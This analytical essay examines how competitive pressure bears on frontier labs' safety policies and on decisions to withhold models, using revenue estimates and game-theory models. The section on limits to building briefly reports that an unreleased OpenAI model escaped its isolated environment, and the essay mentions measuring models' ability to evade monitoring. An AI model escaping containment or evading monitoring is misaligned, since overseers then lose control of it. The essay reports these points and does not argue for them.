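OpenAI hurried out a model it was about to sell anyway, and the evidence doesn't show that Gemini 3 forced it to release one it had meant to withhold. A lab that withholds its strongest model could respond to a rival in the same way, by releasing a weaker but competitive model early. It would need to have that model nearly finished, as OpenAI did, and have another for the next launch.

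## Safety policies and proposals that tie restraint to what rivals do

The argument at OpenAI over delaying GPT-5.2 doesn't seem to have involved safety. An argument over a more dangerous model would, because the large labs have published policies that call for safeguards before release. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises in its policy to withhold a dangerous model regardless of what its rivals do.

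### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's current rules for three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves AI. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical", the level at which it could open up entirely new ways to cause severe harm, also needs safeguards during development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

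OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks in the outside world had really changed. It would also have to publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

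The clause allows OpenAI to release a model sooner but doesn't require it to. A better product from a rival isn't enough to trigger it. Gemini 3 led OpenAI to declare a code red, but it could have triggered the clause only if it had been a high-risk system with weak safeguards.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* goes further and argues that the whole framework isn't much of a commitment, partly because OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions.

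### What Anthropic used to promise

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The second version, from October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the earlier commitment as a promise to reduce the risks of the company's own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same.

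Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It cites a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

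People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by someone at Anthropic published the same day, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay replies that a promise to delay "if needed" would be odd if it really meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Despite the warning, plenty of readers had evidently taken the policy as a promise to stop even if other developers didn't.

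Anthropic replaced the old promise with three narrower ones that each depend on what its competitors do. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
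|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

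The table has no row for a competitor with an equally capable model and weak safeguards, which is the case that matters most here. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the table doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to. If it went ahead because rivals' models already posed the same risks, it would have to explain in a published report how its models compared with theirs. If that comparison played a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the trust that elects most of the board would have to approve the report.

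The policy also seems to have had little to do with the Mythos decision in April. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking ability, and the list of dangerous capabilities in the July version of the policy has no separate entry for hacking. Anthropic withheld the model on its own judgement and could have put it on general sale without breaking any of the three promises, unless it already counted Mythos as highly capable. The policy may matter more for newer models. In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that was the part about automated research, the first two promises would now apply.

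### Google's framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2.0, it said that an open and collaborative approach would help establish common industry standards. That statement doesn't commit Google to withholding a model if other developers ignore those standards.

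The current version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 3.1, dates from April 2026. A newsletter's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it an improvement but finds that it still relies on Google's internal judgement with little outside accountability. A rival's release could therefore influence Google's decision without anyone outside the company knowing.

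### Does withholding help once a rival sells something similar?

The usual defence of these clauses rests on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If criminals can buy an equally good model elsewhere, withholding yours hardly slows them down.

Suppose 1,000 criminals a year use AI to try to break into hospital networks. A rival already sells a model without safeguards, and 50 of the criminals succeed with it. If our lab sold its slightly better model without safeguards, 60 would succeed. Our lab could also sell that model with safeguards that turn away nine criminals in ten, who would then use the rival's model.

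| What our lab does | Successful attacks if the rival sells its model | Successful attacks if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds the model | 50 | 0 |
| Sells it with safeguards | 51 | 6 |
| Sells it without safeguards | 60 | 60 |

(In the second row, 100 criminals get past the safeguards and 6 of them succeed. If the rival sells its model, 45 of the other 900 succeed with that.)

With the rival's model on sale, the lab would prevent one attack a year by withholding its own model rather than selling it with safeguards. Without the rival, it would prevent six. The lab could reasonably decide that preventing one attack isn't worth the lost revenue, especially if the model also helps hospitals find their weak points. But these figures don't justify selling the model without safeguards, which would add ten attacks even with the rival in the market.

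The objection is that the rival could have reasoned the same way. Perhaps it released its model because a third lab was already selling one that allowed 40 attacks, and the third lab had pointed to a fourth whose model allowed 30. Each release after the fourth lab's adds only ten attacks, but together the four releases raise the total from zero to 60. The problem is even worse if two labs sell identical models, because each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would prevent no attacks, although withdrawing both would prevent them all.

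OpenAI's conditions stop some of this. OpenAI couldn't sell without safeguards, because its protections must stay stronger than the rival's. Safeguards that block only half of the criminals would meet that condition, and attacks would rise from 50 to 55. OpenAI would then have to decide whether a 10% increase is "meaningful", with its own revenue at stake. If every lab adopted OpenAI's clause, standards wouldn't keep falling, because a lab that relaxes its rules must still be more careful than the one it cites. But the least careful developer would set the minimum standard, which could be no protection at all if that developer had no policy.

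Anthropic's policy is less restrictive in this example, because the rival is close behind and has no safeguards, so none of the three promises requires a delay. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the new version, says the headline change is that Anthropic no longer commits to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. In GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, AI governance researchers worry that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they still think it is better for a lab to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't fulfill.

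Both policies also depend on knowing how dangerous the rival's model is. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its three situations applies. A lab that wants to sell its own model has a reason to overestimate the danger of its competitor's.

The marginal-risk argument is weaker for theft. A criminal who pays for access to the rival's model doesn't get its weights, and the rival can still add safeguards or close the account. Someone who steals our lab's weights can run the model without safeguards, so the total goes back up to 60 however carefully the lab screens its customers. A rival's similar model doesn't make it much safer to keep the weights in an ordinary data centre, unless the rival's weights are free to download.

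Withholding a model costs a lab the most revenue when a rival sells one that is nearly as good. That is also when the marginal-risk argument is strongest and the clauses allow the most. A lab with a long lead gets the most safety from withholding and gives up the least revenue. These policies therefore require restraint mainly when it costs the lab little revenue.

### Limits on building and limits on selling

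Under a limit on selling, a lab loses revenue immediately but can still use the finished model for its own research. If the limit is on building instead, neither customers nor staff have the new model, and the lab can sell everything it already has in the meantime.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from the isolated environment it was running in, Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, that preliminary evidence suggested its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level in hacking. Sixteen days later, it put GPT-6 Astra on general sale. The pause didn't keep OpenAI's best model off the market, though it may well delay later models and cost the company revenue then.

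A limit on building stronger models could ease some of the competitive pressure if every lab followed it, because no rival would have a much stronger model to release. A lab that followed the limit alone would fall behind more slowly than one that withheld finished models, but it would fall behind in research as well as sales.

### Limits that every lab would share

Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival labs, at a staff meeting in September. By October the industry was discussing three proposals for slowing down, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that it would be hard to get all the leading developers to agree on one.

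On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for how well the company's models predict text and suggested using them to set common limits. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November with the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen them as safety methods improve. Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

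OpenAI argues that the rules have to be shared, because otherwise careful labs would lose ground to the rest. In September, by its own account, it put work on its strongest models on hold, including tests, "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

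The suggested measure is perplexity. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Its loss is an average over all those predictions:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as a choice between eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Labs usually keep these numbers secret. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki conceding that publishing them gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

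Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's figures and offers to work on shared measures, but lists three drawbacks of a limit based on loss.

Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

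Kaplan also thinks labs could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as good. If a rule restricted only pretraining, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

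Kaplan's first objection matters most for revenue, because customers pay for what the finished model can do, and much of that comes from reinforcement learning. Under a limit on loss alone, labs could keep releasing better products, and a lab that withheld its strongest model would face much the same competition as before. Kaplan's broader measures would cover those improvements, but they are harder to agree on because each lab would need to trust the others' tests.

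Both proposals also mainly concern how capable a model labs may build. A lab that stayed under the agreed limit could presumably sell whatever its own safety policy allowed.

### Laws that would apply to every lab

A law could restrain labs more firmly, because a lab can't defend a release by pointing to a rival if the rival isn't allowed to release its model either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes five principles for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Labs would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The law would also set speed limits on AI that improves itself and slow the pace at the frontier generally. The risk assessments would apply to models that labs sell, while the speed limits would restrict what labs build.

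*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the newsletter Transformer, describes three major bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Anthropic also drafted a bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, another of the three, and doubts that it would be better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

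An American approval rule would bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google equally, and could hold back all their strongest models at once. It would have less effect on a Chinese open-weight model like Kimi K3. Congress could ban American companies from hosting such a model, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. American labs would probably cite those models as a reason to relax the rule.

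### Anthropic's pause

Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, as taking the position that the company wouldn't slow down alone. Its behaviour in September had suggested the same. Just after Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, three sources said that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). This is better evidence of competitive pressure on a release than any on record about Fable 5 in June, though it comes from unnamed sources and concerns only a plan.

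On 30 November, twelve days after Anthropic priced its shares, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN).

The pause is compatible with the prospectus if "slowing down" means building more slowly. Amodei still says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, and Anthropic has kept training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the November model scores well above Fable 5.2. Anthropic's researchers may be able to use that model while customers can't.

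Amodei hopes other labs will follow. The essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and job candidates, customers and the press then push its rivals to match it. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that the Race to the Top works better for a company that is ahead. A lab that withheld its best models until it lost its lead would therefore have less influence over the others.

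The pause has probably cost Anthropic very little so far. When Amodei announced the pause, Fable 5.2 was three weeks old and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same list price, was almost two weeks old. The cost would rise if a rival released a clearly better model. That may happen soon, since Pachocki's charts also include an unreleased model from November.

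## A worked estimate of the revenue lost by withholding

We can roughly estimate the revenue a lab loses by withholding its strongest model, including both sales of the model itself and other work that moves to rivals. Suppose a lab would earn 100 from all its products in some period with its strongest model on sale as the flagship, but instead withholds that model for the whole period.

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
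|---|---|---|
| Flagship's share of revenue | 11.4 | Measured: Ramp's July 2026 figure for Claude Fable 5, used as an illustration |
| Price of the next model down, relative to the flagship | 0.5 | Measured: list prices of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 |
| Flagship work that moves to the lab's next model down | 70% | Assumed |
| Share of the other 88.6 that leaves for rivals | 0%, 10% or 30% | Assumed |

The work that moves to the next model down brings in 11.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 4.0, so the lab loses 7.4 of the flagship's 11.4. Switching comes on top of that. If F is the flagship's share, m the fraction of its work that moves to the next model down, r the relative price of that model, and s the leaving rate, then

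loss = F × (1 − m × r) + s × (100 − F)

| What rivals sell | Leaving rate | Lost on the flagship | Lost to switching | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing better than the lab's next model down | 0% | 7.4 | 0 | 7.4 |
| Something better, for a short time | 10% | 7.4 | 8.9 | 16.3 |
| Something better, for a year | 30% | 7.4 | 26.6 | 34.0 |

Anthropic earned $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all its customers resembled Ramp's, these losses would be about $1.3 billion, $2.8 billion and $5.8 billion a quarter.

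Once the leaving rate passes about 8%, the lab loses more from switching than from the missing flagship. Halo revenue has no line of its own because the leaving rate already includes it. (The formula also assumes that everyone who moves to the next model down stays there. Applying the 30% rate to those customers too would add only 1.2.)

### How many customers would leave?

Nobody has measured the rate at which customers leave a lab that withholds its best model, so the three rates are guesses, though some evidence is relevant to each.

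The 0% case resembles spring 2026, when Anthropic gained business customers while Mythos was not on general sale and Opus still led GPT-5.5 in programming.

The nearest evidence for the 10% case is the fall of about 8% in visits to ChatGPT's website around the launch of Gemini 3, though revenue was probably affected less. Short leads seem to be normal. Demirer and colleagues found that the most used model on OpenRouter in 2025 typically held the top position for only a few months.

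Business customers may be slower to leave because they have tested and tuned their software around one model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, suggests this as a reason older versions stay in use after stronger ones appear. In its sample, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together received more requests than the newer V3.2. The study notes that confirming this explanation would require following customers over time.

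The 30% case is the most speculative. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025, so losing 30% in a year is plausible where switching is easy. A 30% loss looks high for customers like those on Azure, most of whom gave over 90% of their work to one model. The elasticity estimates from OpenRouter don't show whether 30% is realistic, because the best of them measures movement between hosts of the same open-weight model.

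A survey gives another rough check. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | 43.5% |
| Downgrade | 21.7% |
| Switch to a competitor | 20.3% |
| Stop using AI tools | 14.5% |

With so few people, the 20.3% could easily be anywhere from 11% to 30%. Falling behind a rival is also different from raising the price, though in both cases the customer gets less for the money than before. People often say they will cancel a subscription and then don't, so the true rate may be lower.

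The rate could depend mostly on the largest customers. The top 1% of spenders bring in about 80% of business revenue, so a lab would lose as much if they moved a quarter of their work elsewhere as it would if every smaller business left.

The leaving rate should also vary with the type of work. In *Pricing and Competition for Generative AI*, Mahmood assumes that customers compare models on price divided by the chance of success for each kind of task. A lab could therefore lose its hardest jobs to a rival and keep most of the routine ones.

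### Changing the other inputs

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Assumption | 0% leaves | 10% leaves | 30% leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 7.4 | 16.3 | 34.0 |
| Flagship has 25% of revenue | 16.3 | 23.8 | 38.8 |
| Only 40% of flagship work moves to the next model down | 9.1 | 18.0 | 35.7 |
| Lab resells half of the computing capacity it frees | 3.7 | 8.1 | 17.0 |

A 25% share is reasonable for a more popular flagship. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 23% of Ramp customers' spending on OpenAI, and Fable accounted for 20% of Anthropic's revenue on Vercel's gateway and 33% on Vantage. When the flagship's share is larger, withholding it is expensive even if no customers leave.

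The 70% is a guess, but it has little effect on the estimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, customers switched from Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one, so a high figure seems plausible for ordinary work. Fable's buyers may be harder to satisfy, because many were paying double for jobs that Opus couldn't do. Even if none of their work moved to Opus, the loss would rise by only 4.0.

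Freed capacity matters more. The last row assumes a server earns the same whichever model it runs, so each lost sale leaves room for another of equal value. If waiting customers would fill half of that room, the loss halves, and if they would fill all of it, the loss disappears. Anthropic might have had such a queue in spring 2026. A lab that has trailed a rival for a year is much less likely to have one, because its customers can buy the rival's better model instead of waiting.

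The table covers only the lab's present sales, but a growing lab can also lose future sales. Suppose its revenue would have doubled from 100 to 200 over the year. It loses 10% of its existing non-flagship business to rivals, but 30% of its new non-flagship business, because new customers haven't built anything around its models. In total, it loses 16.3 on the old business and 34.0 on the new, and ends the year at about 150 instead of 200. It would still report 50% growth, so few outsiders would notice the loss.

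Something similar may have happened to OpenAI in the year to April 2026. VentureBeat (2026) reports that OpenAI's share of American businesses barely grew in that time, while Anthropic's quadrupled.

### When the lab gives in

Let V be the value the lab puts on withholding, in the same units as its revenue. A lab with V = 20 would give up as much as a fifth of its revenue to reduce the risk of theft or misuse, and releases the model once the loss exceeds 20. With the original inputs,

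break-even leaving rate = (V − 7.4) / 88.6

The break-even rate is about 3% for V = 10, 14% for V = 20 and 26% for V = 30. A lab with V below 7.4 would never withhold the model. With V = 20, the lab would keep withholding while a rival led briefly, at a loss of 16.3, but would release the model if it expected the rival to lead for a year. If the flagship brought in 25% of revenue, the break-even rate for V = 20 would drop to 5%.

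Outsiders can't observe V, and a lab under financial pressure can quietly lower it. V may also fall for a good reason, if a rival starts selling an equally dangerous model and withholding prevents less harm than before.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theory paper, models a similar trade-off. A lab in the game can release a model to everyone at once, give defenders access some rounds before attackers, or keep the model from both, and it incurs a fixed cost for each round it keeps the model private. But in the estimate here, the monthly cost rises when a rival takes the lead, so a lab could sensibly plan to withhold a model for three months and change its mind after one.

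The lab also has to act on a forecast. Suppose it expects either that no rival will overtake it, in which case withholding loses 7.4, or that a rival will lead for a year, in which case withholding loses 34.0. With V = 20, it should release once it thinks the chance that a rival will lead is more than about 47%, even if no rival has released anything yet.

### Two labs following the same rule

Now suppose two labs of equal size each have a finished model and V = 20. Customers who leave one lab go to the other. The table shows each lab's gain or loss compared with the case where both release, counting the 20 for any lab that withholds.

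| What the labs do | If 10% would leave | If 30% would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Both withhold | +12.6 each | +12.6 each |
| Only one releases | +8.9 for the lab that releases, +3.7 for the other | +26.6 for the lab that releases, −14.0 for the other |
| Both release | 0 each | 0 each |

At 10%, each lab does better by withholding, whatever the other does. It gets 12.6 rather than 8.9 if the other withholds, and 3.7 rather than 0 if the other releases, so one lab's release wouldn't push the other to follow.

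At 30%, each lab does better by releasing. If the other withholds, the lab can take 26.6 of its business, and if the other releases, the lab has to follow to avoid losing 14.0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both release and end up with 0, though both would have preferred the 12.6 from withholding together. Releasing becomes the better choice above the same break-even rate of 14%, because in this example a lab can win as much from the other as it can lose to it. A lab that applies the release rule therefore has to count the customers it could win as well as the ones it might lose.

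A quick response can prevent the race even at 30%. If the second lab releases its own model four months later and wins its customers back, the first keeps its 26.6 advantage for only a third of the year. That is worth 8.9, less than the 12.6 it would have had if both had kept withholding. A lab with a finished model ready to release may therefore discourage rivals from going first. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 just over three weeks after Gemini 3, but it might not have won back customers as quickly as it lost them.

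Mutual restraint is less stable when labs value safety differently. A lab with V = 5 releases whatever other labs do, because withholding would lose it 7.4 on the flagship alone. The more cautious lab then follows if the leaving rate is above 14%. It may follow even at 10% if the release halves the value of its own restraint to V = 10, since withholding would then leave it 6.3 worse off than releasing.

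*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries that could race to build superintelligence. It finds that the conditions for the frontrunner to pause depend on whether the other country pauses or races. If the other country pauses, it takes less fear of catastrophe to make a frontrunner with a long lead pause too, because that frontrunner is less likely to lose the race. A lab with a long lead is in a similar position, since its second-best model is likely to stay ahead of anything its rival can sell.

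Going second also has an advantage that the table leaves out. In Mahmood's model, a company that sets its price after seeing its competitor's can always win at least one kind of task, while the company that priced first may win none if the tasks are similar enough.

### Cheap models, expensive models and competition

*Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) helps explain where these losses come from. It models a single seller that offers several qualities and can't tell which customers would pay most. The seller's cheap product limits what it can charge for the expensive one.

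Suppose a law firm would pay up to $100 for a lab's flagship model and $60 for its next model down, while a small shop would pay up to $50 and $40. If the lab charges $40 for the cheaper model, the law firm could buy it for $20 less than it is worth to the firm. The lab therefore can't charge more than $80 for the flagship, and earns $120 in all. If the lab makes the cheaper model worse, so that it is worth $45 to the law firm and $35 to the shop, it can charge $35 for that model and $90 for the flagship, and earns $125.

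A lab that withholds its flagship no longer has this reason to keep the cheaper model weak. It could restore the better version and sell it to both customers for $40 each, earning $80 instead of $70. The estimate assumes that the next model down stays the same, so it may overstate the loss for a lab without close competitors.

Competitors make withholding the best model much harder. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) adapts the theory to digital goods, where the seller pays to develop the best version and can then copy or degrade it at no cost. If several firms compete, the price falls to zero for any quality that at least two of them can supply. A lab that withheld its best model would therefore earn nothing from its next best if a rival's model were at least as good, which is far worse than losing 30% of its customers.

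Real labs face less extreme conditions, because running a model costs money and customers disagree about which model is best. Fradkin concludes from how developers divided their work among models on OpenRouter that a lab without the most capable model can still attract plenty of demand and charge a markup.

Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, look at firms that choose their quality first and then their price. With two firms, one offers the best quality possible and the other deliberately offers something worse. Both make a profit, because products that differ compete less on price. If their qualities are u₁ and u₂, with u₂ the higher, and are fairly close, then

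weaker firm's revenue is proportional to (u₂ − u₁) / u₁

better firm's revenue is proportional to (u₂ − u₁) / u₂

If the weaker product has quality 1 and the better one improves from 1.5 to 2, the weaker firm's revenue doubles and the leader's rises by half. If the weaker firm matched the better product instead, competition would push both prices to zero. So a lab with only one serious rival might earn more by selling a clearly weaker, cheaper model than by releasing its strongest one in response. It would still earn much less than the leader. In this example, if the richest customers have three times the income of the poorest, the leader earns 12.5 times as much as the weaker firm.

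The result reverses with three or more firms. The firm with the lowest quality sells nothing at a positive price, so they all move to the top quality and profits disappear. The AI market has at least three leading American labs and Chinese labs not far behind, so this version probably describes the pressure to release better than the two-firm version does. But it assumes that all customers rank the products the same way and that each buys from only one firm. Many AI customers rank the products differently and buy from several firms, which is one reason a lab can fall behind and still keep most of its revenue.
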